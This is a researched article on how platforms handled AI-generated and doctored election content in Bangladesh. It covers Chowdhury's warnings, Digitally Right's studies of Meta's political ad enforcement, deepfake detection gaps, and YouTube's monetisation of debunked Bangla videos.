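# Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury on how platforms handled AI-generated election content in Bangladesh

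## Chowdhury's warning before the January 2024 election

Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury is a Bangladeshi journalist and media researcher who founded and runs Digitally Right, a research organisation in Dhaka. Chowdhury's background is mainly in broadcasting. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's staff profile, *Miraj Ahmed Chowdhury*, Chowdhury reported on business and economics and investigated Bangladeshi politicians' lobbying in the United States and the cyber heist at Bangladesh Bank, the central bank. Chowdhury also edited the network's Bangla edition. Splice Media's *Miraj Chowdhury* credits Chowdhury with nearly 18 years in journalism, research and media development.

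Digitally Right trains at-risk journalists and activists in digital security, publishes policy research and runs Dismislab, a disinformation research unit that fact-checks claims and studies social media platforms. When the organisation joined an international digital rights forum, Chowdhury spoke of wanting to bring "ground perspectives from countries like Bangladesh" to the discussion, as quoted in Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes New Member*. Chowdhury's recorded remarks on AI itself are few and short. Most of the detail about AI fakes in Bangladeshi elections comes from Dismislab's staff or from people with no tie to Digitally Right.

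Bangladesh, a country of about 170 million people, held an election on 7 January 2024. Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina, leader of the Awami League, was seeking another term. Her government had arrested thousands of opposition leaders and activists, and the main opposition party, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), boycotted the election. The winner was so certain that it became known as a "dummy vote", according to Prothom Alo's *Deepfake and cheapfake fears in elections*. Student-led protests forced Hasina out later that year, and the country next elected a parliament in February 2026.

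AI-generated content is video, images or sound made wholly or partly with a generative AI tool. A deepfake is media made or altered with AI that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A cheapfake is misleading media made by ordinary editing without AI, such as stitched clips or a doctored photograph. A common kind in Bangladesh is the forged "photo card", which imitates the quotation graphics that news outlets post on Facebook.

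### The Financial Times report

A little over three weeks before the vote, Parkin (2023) reported in the Financial Times article *Deepfakes for $24 a month* that pro-government outlets and influencers in Bangladesh had been promoting disinformation made with cheap AI tools. The online news outlet BD Politico, for example, posted a studio segment on X in September. It cut between images of rioting and a "World News" presenter who accused American diplomats of interfering in Bangladeshi elections and blamed them for political violence. The presenter was "Edward", a stock avatar from HeyGen, a Los Angeles company whose video generator cost as little as $24 a month. By the definitions above, the segment was AI-generated content but hardly a deepfake, because the speaker was an invented newsreader rather than a known person.

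The Facebook clip of Tarique Rahman, a BNP leader living in exile, was a deepfake. It showed him suggesting that the party "keep quiet" about Gaza so as not to displease the United States. That position could have ruined him in a Muslim-majority country with strong sympathy for the Palestinians. The Tech Global Institute, a technology policy think tank, and Witness, a human rights non-profit, both judged the video likely to be AI-generated. A BNP official, AKM Wahiduzzaman, told Parkin that Meta usually ignored the party's requests to take such content down. When the Financial Times asked Meta about the video, the company removed it.

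A third video, made with the Israeli platform D-ID, showed Rashed Iqbal Khan, the leader of the BNP's youth wing, lying about his age. D-ID said it was taking measures to block the user. X, BD Politico and HeyGen did not respond to the newspaper.

Chowdhury appears in two short paragraphs of the article. Chowdhury said AI disinformation was "still at an experimentation level", and Parkin paraphrases Chowdhury as saying that most fakes were still made with conventional photo and video editors. Chowdhury nevertheless saw a large threat in tools that let people produce disinformation "at a mass scale", and said a platform's attention to a country "depends on how important it is as a market".

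### How much AI there was

The best-known AI fakes of the election appeared after the Financial Times report. BOOM (2024), an Indian fact-checking outlet with a Bangladesh team, reported that videos surfaced on Facebook on the eve of the poll in which two independent candidates seemed to withdraw, Abdullah Nahid Nigar in the Gaibandha-1 constituency and Beauty Begum in Bogura-2. Dismislab's Raso examined the Nigar video in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*. It was circulating on polling day, while Nigar was visiting polling centres, and its caption, in her name, asked people to vote for her Jatiya Party rival. The lips did not match the words, the voice was not hers, and the picture came from her own Facebook profile.

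In *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*, Dismislab's review of the election, Aman reported that both videos used still photographs of the candidates animated with AI, computer-generated voices and very similar wording. The two Facebook pages that spread them had started on the same day. Some commenters wrote things like "Good initiative taken", which Aman read as a sign that many viewers believed the announcement. A few comments are weak evidence of that, since supporters of the rival could have written them. The election results don't settle the question either, because Nigar won and Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes.

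False claims that candidates had withdrawn also spread without AI, and Aman recorded them in three more constituencies. One candidate said hackers had posted the news from his account, someone opened a fake account in another's name, and a third was the subject of a forged photo card. People also passed off old footage as new evidence of rigging and an old photograph of a queue as proof of a good turnout. Others invented quotations from Joe Biden and the European Union. Aman concluded that AI-generated disinformation "was not widespread in the election". A year later, Toma (2025) wrote in *GenAI Storms Bangladesh’s Pre-Election Campaigns* of "only a handful" of AI incidents in 2024.

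Aman and Toma both wrote for Dismislab, so their agreement with Chowdhury is not an independent check. Others came to much the same view. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, founder of the Tech Global Institute and a former Meta executive, wrote in *Political cheap fakes are a blind spot for platforms* (2024) that cheapfakes figured in nearly half of the misinformation and disinformation around the election and deepfakes in less than 2 percent. She did not say who had done the counting. BOOM called political deepfakes in Bangladesh "sparse". These accounts are hard to reconcile with some of the press coverage of the time, such as The Christian Science Monitor's *Could TikTok hoaxes tip upcoming South Asian elections?*, which described feeds in Bangladesh and three other countries as "flooded" with AI fabrications.

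A low count of incidents does not necessarily mean low exposure. Researchers in Bangladesh tend to count fact-checks. Fact-Watch (2024), for example, based its study of the election period on 200 reports from four fact-checking organisations, which did not include Dismislab. Such a sample omits clips that nobody debunked and gives widely watched clips the same weight as those hardly anyone saw. Election tallies could also easily miss explicit AI-generated videos. Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) mentions that such videos of several female leaders circulated widely around the vote.

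Chowdhury appears to have described the situation in December 2023 correctly. It is less clear why there was so little AI-generated content. The word "experimentation" suggests that campaigners had not yet mastered the tools. Sumon Rahman, a fact-checker and media researcher at the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh, told BOOM that investment in deepfakes stayed small because the competition "lost its momentum after the opposition's boycott". Global Voices said this was "possibly" the reason. If Rahman is right, the January 2024 count is weak evidence of what the technology could already do, because few people had a reason to pay for it.

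This also makes the election a poor test of Chowdhury's warning about mass production. The two withdrawal videos show how it might work, since anyone with the script needs only a new photograph for each constituency, but there were only two of them. The volume came later, and by mid-2025 Toma was finding AI-made campaign videos almost daily.

### Whether attention follows the market

In the remark about markets, Chowdhury claimed that platforms give Bangladesh little attention and that its small commercial weight is the reason. Parkin printed no figures from Chowdhury for either claim.

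The evidence for poor service is fairly good. Wahiduzzaman was an interested party, but the Rahman video supports his complaint. Meta was evidently able to assess the clip, since it took it down once a foreign newspaper asked. Other complaints also suggest poor service, though they concern hate speech and incitement rather than AI. In June 2022 a Meta official, Nawab Osman, announced that the company had hired Bangladeshi experts who knew the language and culture, and conceded under questioning that it had to do more, according to The Financial Express' *Meta hires local experts to prevent hate speech through Facebook in Bangladesh*. In December 2025 mobs attacked the offices of two leading newspapers after threats against them had circulated on social media for months. The telecommunications regulator then asked Meta for "stricter, faster, and more contextual" enforcement and stronger Bengali-language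 moderation, as quoted in JURIST's *Amnesty International warns Meta policies may fuel violence in Bangladesh*.

Global Voices reported that in May 2024, nearly five months after the vote, Meta announced it had removed 50 accounts and 98 pages that had posed as news outlets or as the BNP. Meta linked them to people associated with the Awami League and its research wing. TikTok removed 2,358 accounts from a covert network on its platform.

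*Think Outside the Data* (2025) sets out two explanations from the research literature for the companies' motives. One is Chowdhury's, that companies lack a financial incentive to pay for moderation in less profitable markets. The usual evidence is that Meta spent 87% of its global misinformation budget on the United States, home to 10% of its users. That figure dates from 2021 and combines all other countries, so it cannot show what Meta spends on Bangla. Meta could also have spent the most in the United States because its own legislators and journalists are watching there.

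The other explanation is technical. Automated moderation learned mostly from English, and many languages lack the data to train it. Bangla is an odd case here, because it is in no sense a small language. MultiLingual's *Facebook linguistic gaps allow hate speech to spread* puts it at 265 million speakers, more than German and Japanese combined. What researchers lacked was labelled examples. The survey of earlier work in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) starts with a 2019 system trained on about 5,000 Facebook comments, which was right 70% of the time. A 2021 system had some 44,000 posts and reached 85%. A 2022 language model trained on a large body of Bangla text scored 0.92 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The test sets and measures differ, so these numbers do not form a clean trend. Still, academic teams made this progress on what were presumably academic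 budgets, and that makes it hard to keep the two explanations apart. If Meta was short of labelled Bangla data, it could have paid people to produce some, and whether it chose to is again a question about money. (Better classifiers would not solve everything: *Beyond Benchmarks* also warns that automated systems may suppress legitimate speech, especially political speech and satire.)

Comparing the number of Bangla moderators with the numbers for other languages, and then with users and revenue in each market, would help test Chowdhury's explanation. Amnesty International said in *Bangladesh* (2026), a March statement, that it had asked Meta for data on its Bangla moderation staffing, reports of content targeting minorities, and enforcement. It had also written to Meta on 10 February, two days before the 2026 election, to ask what the company was doing to keep Facebook from becoming a human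 rights risk. Meta replied that it could not respond within the two weeks allowed, a period that ran past polling day. Amnesty's statement gives no staffing figures. Without them, Chowdhury's explanation remains a plausible guess, and Meta's failure to answer in time is not evidence of a commercial motive.

Market size may not be the only thing that moves a platform, and the government elected in 2026 is trying legal compulsion. According to *Bangladesh plans cyber law overhaul to force Meta to remove harmful content* (2026), the home minister told Parliament in June that a revised Cyber Security Act would require foreign platforms to remove harmful content within a fixed time, with a target of 24 hours. There is reason for concern because under an earlier law, the Digital Security Act, complainants and the authorities brought 7,001 cases against 21,867 people, including 451 journalists,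 in five years, by a count that Global Voices cites.

### Diya on detection and denial

Diya also spoke to Parkin for the December 2023 article and agreed with Chowdhury that platforms took the problem less seriously outside the West, but emphasized different points. Google and Meta had just announced that political advertisers would have to disclose digital alterations. Diya expected this to do little in Bangladesh, where advertisements are a smaller part of political communication (Digitally Right has separately studied Meta's advertising rules there). Diya saw the lack of reliable tools for detecting AI-generated content as a primary difficulty, and said off-the-shelf products did particularly badly in languages other than English.

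Sam Gregory of Witness backed this up in WIRED's *AI-Fakes Detection Is Failing Voters in the Global South* (2024). He said that most tools offered 85 to 90 percent confidence at best, and that the level fell sharply for material from places like Bangladesh or Senegal because developers had favoured American-accented English and Western faces. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured a smaller gap. It gathered suspected fakes that circulated in 2024, in 52 languages, and retrained open-source detectors on part of the collection. The retrained audio detectors were 7.21% less accurate on other languages than on English, and background music lowered their accuracy by 17.94%. No commercial product in the test reached 90% accuracy on video, audio or images, so English speakers were not well served either.

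Newer tests show that audio detectors do not always work best on English. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages, not including Bengali. One detector caught 99.8% of the Chechen fakes, about 6% of the English ones and almost none of the Hindi ones. The speech generators also varied between languages, so language alone does not explain the differences. In *AT-ADD* (2026), a detection contest, the winning system scored 90.15% on languages with little training data and 91.83% on those with plenty, while the other leading entries scored 3.5 to 7.5 points lower on the languages with little data. *BanglaFake* (2025) now provides Bengali training material, with more than 13,000 fake utterances and 12,000 real ones. Diya's complaint was fair in 2023, but the best systems have since closed most of the gap. Fact-checkers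 in Dhaka may not be able to use systems that good, however. Gregory told WIRED that the free tools available to most journalists are extremely inaccurate.

Better detectors might not have changed much in January 2024. Raso exposed the Nigar video by watching Nigar's lips, comparing her voice and looking at that day's photographs, and cited no detection software. The problem was that the video was already circulating on polling day.

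Diya told Parkin that the greater threat, which even removing every fake would not end, was that politicians could use the mere possibility of deepfakes to discredit real evidence. In the example from India, a politician dismissed a leaked recording about corruption in his party as fake, and fact-checkers then rejected his claim. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a similar episode in Ghana, where a vice-presidential candidate called a video of himself a deepfake although it showed a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter from several camera angles. Unreliable detectors make such denials easier, because a politician can cite a tool that wrongly flags genuine footage. For Bangladesh, the danger was still a prediction. Aman, Raso and BOOM describe many fakes from the January 2024 campaign, but no politician who successfully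 dismissed a real recording as fake.

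## The study of Meta's political advertising rules

On 25 December 2023, thirteen days before the election, Digitally Right published *Hits and Misses*, a study of how Meta enforced its political advertising rules in Bangladesh. The study examined whether voters could find out who had paid for an ad. It did not look for AI-generated content, but it is relevant because Meta can apply its new disclosure rule for digitally altered political ads only to ads it recognises as political. Meta relies mainly on software to recognise them, and that software must work in Bangla and identify Bangladeshi parties and politicians.

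### The disclaimer and the Ad Library

A political ad disclaimer is the "paid for by" notice that Meta requires on ads about elections, politics or social issues. The advertiser has to give the full name of whoever is paying, with an address, phone number, website and email address. Abrar, a Dismislab researcher, explained in *Meta failed to identify 25 percent of political ads* (2025) that advertisers can supply these details unprompted. If they don't, Meta's automated system is supposed to detect the ad and prompt the advertiser for the details, and Meta takes the ad down if the advertiser doesn't provide them.

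The Ad Library is Meta's public, searchable archive of advertising. An ordinary ad stays in it only while the ad is running. A political ad stays for seven years, along with its dates, its estimated cost, the number of times it appeared and the age, gender and region of the people it targeted. When Meta misses a political ad, voters don't see a disclaimer, and the ad leaves the archive when it stops running. Missed ads are also hard to study because researchers have to find them while they are running.

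Digitally Right looked for both under-enforcement and over-enforcement of Meta's political advertising rules. Under-enforcement is failing to apply a rule to content it covers, such as leaving a political ad without a disclaimer. Over-enforcement is applying a rule to content it does not cover, such as demanding a disclaimer from someone selling textbooks.

### Ordinary ads that Meta marked as political

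Meta began publishing figures on political ad spending in Bangladesh on 7 September 2022, and the researchers studied the year that followed. Advertisers spent $369,786 on 62,455 political ads in that year, according to The New Nation's *Political parties spend Tk 4cr on Facebook adverts*. The researchers looked at 355 pages that had each spent more than $100, according to Prothom Alo's *How much parties spend on political advertising in Facebook*. Of these, 72 had put themselves in Meta's political category. The other 283, which included commercial pages and news outlets, had published 43,630 ads, from which the researchers sampled 1,420.

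They judged that Meta had wrongly classed about 25% of the sample, or about 355 ads, as political. (The match with the 355 pages is a coincidence.) All of the sampled ads came from the political part of the archive, so the 25% is the share of flagged ads that were not political. Nobody can use the archive to work out the share of ordinary ads that Meta flagged by mistake, because ordinary ads disappear from it when they end. Likewise, the study's figure of 43% for commercial pages does not mean that Meta flagged 43% of the ads that shops placed.

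If the sample was representative, Meta wrongly flagged around 10,900 of the 43,630 ads. That would be about 17% of all 62,455 political ads in the archive, even if Meta made no such mistakes on any other page.

Some of the errors look like crude word matching. The Business Standard's *Meta falls short in detecting political ads in Bangladesh* reports that the word "Minister" led Meta's system to class ads for electronic appliances and a matchmaking service as political, and that "winner" caused similar errors. Other cases are more debatable. The researchers thought the system had classed ads for guidebooks, job services, visas and study abroad as political because it treated them as ads about social issues. The rule on what counts as a social issue is vague, so part of the 25% depends on how the researchers interpreted it.

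A seller whose ad is mistakenly flagged as political must hand over identifying details or lose the ad. Md. Pizuar Hossain, a law lecturer at East West University who was involved in the study, told Abrar that ads in the political category also take time to approve and reach fewer people.

### Political ads that Meta missed

To find under-enforcement, the researchers searched the library for 30 words on four days over four months. They found 50 active ads with a plainly political message that Meta had not marked as political, and 48% of these came from the pages of politicians or parties. One had been running for 372 days and received a million impressions.

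Most of the 50 ads should have been easy to recognise. More than 90% named a party or a political figure in the text, and 72% showed a leader's photograph or a party symbol. The first figure partly reflects the method, since a keyword search mostly finds ads that contain the keywords. Both Meta and the researchers could have missed an ad that made its point with a picture or a slogan.

The researchers established that Meta was missing simple cases, some of them for months. They could not use the 50 ads to calculate the share of political ads Meta missed overall, because they did not know how many were running on those four days, including ones they could not find with their 30 words.

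The researchers also found identical ads that Meta had marked as political on some pages but not on others. Poor handling of Bangla can't fully explain the difference, because the wording was the same. Perhaps Meta's system takes into account who posts an ad, or perhaps it had not reviewed every copy. Meta did not comment on the study, according to *'Ghost' political adverts*, a Prothom Alo editorial.

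### Who was paying

The researchers then examined 314 disclaimers. Nine advertisers, including a mayoral candidate and two politicians, had supplied none of the required information, but Meta ran their ads anyway. The address was vague or incomplete in 80% of the disclaimers, and 47% gave only the name of a district. Only 17% had a full, working address. Instead of a website, 58% gave a Facebook page, which leads voters back to the source of the ad.

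The *Prothom Alo* editorial misread this as saying that 80% of ads in Bangladesh broke Meta's policy. The 80% refers to the quality of the addresses in the 314 disclaimers.

Chowdhury called it natural for parties to spend money on reaching voters. But The Business Standard also reported Chowdhury's view that voters need to know who paid for an ad if they are to make an informed choice. Chowdhury told Prothom Alo that the platform was responsible for ensuring this.

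The spending figures show why it mattered who paid for political ads in this election. The BNP's two main pages spent about $16,000 over the year and the Awami League's own page only $2,856, so a voter who looked at official party pages would have thought the opposition was spending far more. Prothom Alo reported that campaigning for the government and the Awami League was greater overall because it ran through many other pages. The New Nation's list includes $7,627 from a page called Amar Netri Amar Ahongkar ("My Leader, My Pride"), and a voter cannot tell from the name whether the money came from a party, a minister or an enthusiast.

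### When the missed ad is a deepfake

In the autumn of 2024, Dismislab found a case in which how Meta sorted ads affected a rule about AI. Toma reported in *Deepfake videos turn political figures into gambling promoters on Facebook* that over 140 Facebook ads carried nine deepfake videos promoting gambling apps. Many used the face and voice of Muhammad Yunus, the Nobel laureate who led the interim government after Hasina's fall. In one, a fake Yunus promised viewers at least 50,000 taka a month for playing two or three hours a day.

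Meta classed only one of the nine videos as political, apparently because its system recognised a picture of Hasina. The other eight ran as ordinary ads, so the requirement to disclose AI in political ads did not apply to them. Toma was unsure whether it should have, since Meta exempts some ads whose main purpose is to sell something. But according to the wording Abrar later quoted in *Undetected political ads slip through Meta’s system as Bangladesh heads for elections*, the exemption does not cover product ads that mention politicians. For the requirement to apply, Meta would have had to regard the unelected head of an interim government as a politician, which seems reasonable.

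Correct sorting probably would not have stopped the ads. The one video that Meta classed as political appeared 132 times on 45 pages without a disclaimer, and people running a gambling scam are unlikely to disclose that they used AI. Meta also had a simpler reason to reject all nine, since it allows gambling ads in only 34 countries and Bangladesh is not one of them. Fact-Watch had debunked one of the videos in August, and it came back as an ad. A year later Abrar was still finding gambling ads in the library every day, now with AI-generated characters, some of them at political rallies featuring well-known leaders.

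### Dismislab's counts in 2025

Dismislab tested Meta's system again in September 2025, when Dhaka University students elected their central union, a vote with a long history in national politics. Two days before polling, Abrar searched the Ad Library for "DUCSU", the union's initials, and kept the 231 ads that asked for votes. Meta had marked 66% of them as political, removed another 9% because the advertiser gave no disclaimer, and missed the remaining 25%, or about 58 ads.

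This 25% is the share of political ads that Meta failed to flag in 2025, whereas the 25% in *Hits and Misses* was the share of flagged ads in 2023 that were not political. The 2025 figure is probably too low, because the library still held flagged ads from as far back as 21 August but only those unflagged ads that were active on the day of the search. There is a smaller bias in the other direction, because Meta might have flagged some of the newer ads later.

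Meta applies its election rules to student elections. Abrar pointed to student elections in India, Nepal and Sri Lanka where Meta had removed ads for lacking disclaimers, and in Dhaka it applied the rule to three-quarters of the ads. But it did so unevenly, removing two ads from one candidate for general secretary and leaving up five without disclaimers on pages associated with a rival. Hossain argued that this gives an advantage to candidates whose ads Meta misses, since they avoid the delay and the loss of reach.

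Abrar's next count covered 7 to 12 December 2025, two months before the national election. At least 502 ads used the name of a party or leader, and Meta had failed to class at least 41 of them, about 8%, as political. Thirty-two of the 41 directly promoted a party or politician, including one from the official page of a senior BNP leader with a call to "vote for the right leadership". Abrar also counted at least 42 ads for T-shirts, hoodies, books and other goods with party names or logos, which Meta's rules also treat as political. Including those would bring the share that Meta missed to about 15%.

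The fall from 25% is not good evidence of progress because the two searches were too different. In December Abrar searched for parties and national leaders, the names that Meta's system is most likely to detect. A student union ad might mention only a candidate and a campus panel.

Abrar concluded that Meta's system was weak at understanding Bangla and local politics. The counts are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it. They cover only Bangladesh, so they do not allow a comparison with Meta's performance in English, and Meta had also treated ads with the same language differently in the student election. Together, the studies suggest that Meta recognises most Bangladeshi political ads that are easy to find by keyword, but misses enough to make its archive unreliable. All three studies came from Chowdhury's organisation, and Hossain, the outside expert in both of Abrar's articles,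 had been involved in the first study.

### What Digitally Right asked for

In *Hits and Misses*, Digitally Right mainly asked Meta for regular, Bangladesh-specific audits of the keywords it uses to recognise political ads. It also asked platforms to work with local groups, and called on the Election Commission or the government to require every platform to publish data on political ads in the country. Chowdhury himself endorsed this last request, saying the data would help the commission and election observers spot candidates who spread disinformation or hate speech through paid campaigns. Meta was the only large company publishing such data. According to Abrar, Google and YouTube still published none for Bangladesh in 2025, and TikTok did not accept political ads.

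A keyword audit should help with both kinds of error, because Meta could stop flagging "Minister" in an appliance ad and start flagging the names of party symbols. It would help less if the system does not work from a list of words. Chowdhury noted in *How Critical Voices are Taken Down on Social Media* (2020), an essay for the Global Network Initiative, that Facebook had described its moderation software as machine learning that recognises patterns. Testing such software on a large set of Bangladeshi ads already sorted by hand would be more informative. The 2020 essay recommended regular third-party audits of the data that trains Facebook's AI, which would be closer to such a test than the keyword audit is.

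Compulsory disclosure has a related weakness, since an archive of political ads contains only the ads that a platform recognises as political. A law requiring YouTube to open an archive would not make YouTube better at identifying the ads that belong in it.

Some of the cooperation took place in January 2026, when UNESCO and Digitally Right held a workshop for more than 20 civil society organisations. Meta and TikTok staff joined online to explain their moderation and reporting procedures, according to Dhaka Tribune (2026).

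### How much advertising matters

Diya objects that ads are a smaller part of political communication in Bangladesh. Her objection applies to this whole line of research, and the spending figures are consistent with it. Spending for 2022–23 was less than one US cent for each of the country's 43 million Facebook users. Before the 2026 election, political spending on Facebook between 25 December and 23 January was about $75,000, according to DigiBanglaTech's *Bangladesh Election Social Media Spend Hits Millions* (2026). That is more than double the monthly average for 2022–23 but still very little for a national campaign.

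The covert pro-Awami League network that Meta removed in 2024 had spent even less, only $60 on ads, according to a Meta report cited by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB. Because it advertised so little, even a perfect ad archive would have revealed almost nothing about it.

These totals leave out the ads that Meta missed, and a small budget can buy a large audience, as the ad with a million impressions shows. Ads may also have mattered more to the opposition. Ruhul Kabir Rizvi of the BNP told Prothom Alo that the party used its Facebook pages because the government controlled the media. Even so, Diya seems right that rules for ads can catch only a small part of the AI-generated content in a Bangladeshi election.

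The ad studies are more useful as a test of what Meta can do. Meta reviews every ad and earns money from each one it accepts. If its software still misses a party's name in ads, there is little reason to expect it to work better on ordinary posts, which are far more numerous. This is an inference, because Meta may use different systems for ads and posts.

### The risk of stricter enforcement

Chowdhury's earlier work was about platforms removing too much. In *How Social Media Platforms Can Better Protect Sensitive Speech* (2020), Chowdhury described how Facebook had blocked Golam Mortuza, a magazine editor, three times in two years. Chowdhury suspected that politically backed trolls were mass-reporting critics, or that officials were informally pressuring the company. Facebook reported hardly any restrictions on profiles at the government's request, but a state monitoring agency said it had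 persuaded Facebook to block 1,332 fake accounts, groups and pages.

For the second 2020 essay, Chowdhury identified 40 journalists, bloggers and activists who had reportedly lost accounts, and interviewed 17 of them. Eight said trolls had reported their profiles as fake. Facebook turned one blogger's account into a memorial page after someone sent it "official" proof of his death. Nine of the 17 (53%) never got their accounts back. The interviews show how people could use Facebook's own procedures against its users, but not how often Facebook made such mistakes, because the group was small and chosen for having complaints.

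*Hits and Misses* counted wrongly flagged ads as well as missed political ads, so Digitally Right was not simply asking for more enforcement. A stricter system would catch more undeclared ads but also block more appliance sellers and critics. The remedies Chowdhury proposed in 2020 included better-checked software and staff who know the language and the country, which should reduce both kinds of error.

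The request for a government mandate is harder to defend. Transparency International Bangladesh's *Repackaged, Not Reformed* (2026) counts more than 4,500 people who faced repression under the Digital Security Act, which is well below the figure Global Voices cites but still large. Arrests continued after the change of government. Human Rights Watch reported in April 2026 that the authorities had arrested at least four people over posts supposedly critical of the government of Tarique Rahman, the new prime minister and the BNP leader whom the 2023 Gaza deepfake had targeted.

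Bangladeshi law has been moving towards more state power over content. The government enacted a Cyber Protection Act on 10 April 2026, amended it on 30 June, and then drafted further amendments. Rights groups objected in September that these appeared to copy parts of the Digital Security Act (Front Line Defenders, *Draft Cyber Protection (Amendment) Act 2026 poses serious risk*). In November Amnesty International warned that the draft would let government agencies remove or block broad categories of content, including material that "undermines" integrity or dignity. A ministry official, Muhammad Anwar Uddin, had defended the new digital laws in April as necessary and said later amendments could correct any flaws (Bangla Outlook, *Bangladesh digital laws still threaten free speech and privacy, rights groups warn*, 2026).

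Digitally Right has become warier of regulation. Its head of research, Titir Abdullah, said in November 2025 that officials were hastily drafting election rules with unclear definitions, and that such laws "are often used to suppress legitimate criticism and dissent", as quoted in DigiBanglaTech's *Disinformation Dilemma* (2025). The organisation also found that the Election Commission, its preferred regulator in 2023, lacked adequate policies and technical capacity. According to Bangla Outlook, Chowdhury said at a conference in April 2026 that neither governments nor corporations alone should control digital governance, and that civil society, the media and marginalised communities needed a say.

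Chowdhury can consistently support a duty to publish ad data and oppose a power to delete posts, because the duty is much narrower. But publishing the data could endanger advertisers, since a full disclaimer includes an address and a phone number, and the authorities in Bangladesh have arrested people for what they post. Some of the advertisers who gave only a district may have been hiding the source of their money, while others may have been protecting themselves. A safer mandate would require platforms to verify each payer and publish the name and the amount, but keep private individuals' addresses and phone numbers off the public page, though the police may still be able to find someone by name alone.

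## False Bangla videos on YouTube and the limits of fact-checking

A false video on YouTube can earn money for its uploader, because companies pay YouTube to show ads on it and YouTube may share the revenue. *Misinformation on YouTube*, a study by Raso that Dismislab published in July 2024, examined 700 Bangla videos making claims that fact-checkers had already found false. The sample covers all kinds of misinformation, and Raso did not count how many of the videos were AI-generated. The manipulated videos described in the study mostly combine footage and photographs from unrelated events.

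The researchers started with 2,042 fact-checks that seven organisations, including Dismislab, published between January and September 2023. In November and December they searched YouTube for the false claims and kept only the first matching video for each. The 700 videos they found were still online in March 2024. A quarter were about politics, the largest topic, including false reports of a military coup and of American sanctions on Bangladeshi officials. Of the 20 channels that posted the most political falsehoods, 18 were dubious operations that often posed as news outlets.

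YouTube had verified 89 of the 541 channels in the sample, or 16.5%. Some belonged to established media, which were the main source of false videos about sports and disasters. The study has no comparison group of channels that posted accurate news, so it can't show whether verified channels were more reliable than unverified ones.

The researchers watched each video twice and saw ads on 165 of the 558 full-length ones, about 30%. They left out the 142 Shorts, YouTube's brief clips, which do not usually show the kind of ad they were counting. The true share was probably higher, since YouTube places ads by auction and a video with no ad on two viewings may have one on the third. YouTube earned money from these ads, but Raso could not tell whether the uploaders did, because in November 2023 YouTube had stopped showing a channel's monetisation status in its page code.

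### What happened to the reported videos

The team reported all 700 videos to YouTube from six accounts, attached links to the fact-checks and waited four months. YouTube removed 22 videos and age-restricted three, one of them at the uploader's request. It therefore acted on 25 of the 668 videos whose outcome the researchers could see, or less than 4%. The other 32 were missing from their report history, and 21 of those were no longer available. Even if YouTube had removed all 21, it would have acted on less than 7% of the sample.

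YouTube does not ban all misinformation, so most of the remaining 93% is not necessarily under-enforcement. Its policy covers certain kinds, such as content that could cause real-world harm, technically manipulated content and content that interferes with democratic processes. Raso therefore looked for videos that matched the examples in YouTube's rules, and described eight that stayed up. Three falsely announced the deaths of public officials, including the prime minister; two falsely showed the military attacking protesters; and three had deceptive titles or thumbnails. These look like real failures, but Raso did not say how many of the 700 videos broke a rule, so there is no way to calculate how often YouTube failed to enforce its rules. The sample also excludes any false video that YouTube removed before the researchers searched for it, which makes YouTube look worse.

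In 17 of the 25 cases where YouTube restricted a video, whether through a human reviewer or an automated system, it left up other videos making the same claim.

The study also shows that publishing a correction does little by itself. Fact-checkers had debunked every claim in the sample before the researchers searched for it. But fact-checks appear on other websites, and YouTube does not routinely attach them to the videos they discuss. Its advertising rules also did not list misinformation as content that should not carry ads. A viewer could therefore see an ad on a debunked video but no correction. In 2022, 80 fact-checking groups asked YouTube to display debunks on the videos themselves.

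The channel Sabai Sikhi had posted nine of the false videos, which disappeared after Dismislab published a report in March 2024. Raso did not know whether YouTube or the channel's owner had removed them. Publicity may work better than YouTube's reporting form. It worked when the Financial Times asked Meta about the Tarique Rahman deepfake, but two cases are weak evidence.

### Chowdhury's appeal to advertisers

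Chowdhury's recorded comment on the study addressed the companies whose ads appeared on the videos. Prothom Alo's *YouTube profits from misinformation* reports that Chowdhury said advertisers should be more careful about where their ads appear and speak up about it. This fits Chowdhury's earlier view that a platform's attention depends on the size of the market. If that is right, YouTube would probably respond more to advertisers than to researchers.

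There is a precedent from 2017, when major brands withdrew their ads from YouTube after the ads appeared beside offensive content, including videos by groups affiliated with terrorists. YouTube then made extensive changes to its moderation and monetisation policies.

Bangladeshi advertisers would find it hard to do what Chowdhury asked, though. Most choose an audience and leave the placement to YouTube's software. A representative of a large financial technology company told Raso that the company could not see in advance which video would carry its ad. Advertisers can check afterwards and exclude a channel, but this takes time when a campaign runs across thousands of videos. They could exclude some sensitive subjects from the start, but not misinformation. Choosing approved channels one by one costs more and reaches fewer people.

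Large brands acting together would have a better chance. The ads in the sample came from only 83 brands, a third of them foreign. The mobile operator Robi and PepsiCo's energy drink Sting were among the brands advertised most often.

### Doctored talk shows

Toma's *YouTube fuels fake talk show boom as real voices lose ground* (2025) showed that a channel could build its whole output on deception without needing AI. Toma searched YouTube for the talk show of Khaled Muhiuddin, a well-known host, and flagged about 50 suspicious channels. In the last week of March 2025, 29 of them posted at least one doctored talk show. Dismislab reviewed 288 videos, about ten per channel, averaging 12,000 views.

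All 288 videos reused other people's material. The editors cut interviews together, laid unrelated audio over them and added false headlines. In one video, Muhiuddin appeared to host Sheikh Hasina and her rival, the former prime minister Khaleda Zia. It had 135,000 views on YouTube and more than 200,000 on Facebook, although Hasina's voice drifted out of sync and Muhiuddin's gestures repeated. Another video announced that Muhammad Yunus had resigned after a trip to China, but the commentator it showed had been discussing what the trip meant for diplomacy.

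About 90% of the videos carried ads. Toma's team also looked for AI-generated elements but gave no count, and Toma's examples use cheapfake techniques. AI labels, even when uploaders apply them, do not address such videos.

The two studies detected ads and chose their samples differently, so they do not show that the share of false videos with ads tripled in a year. Raso's team watched for ads, while Toma's checked each page's source code for a marker that ads were active. Raso had decided against tools that rely on this marker because their results were often inconsistent. Toma also selected channels that were posting doctored talk shows, whereas Raso's sample included news organisations that had made mistakes.

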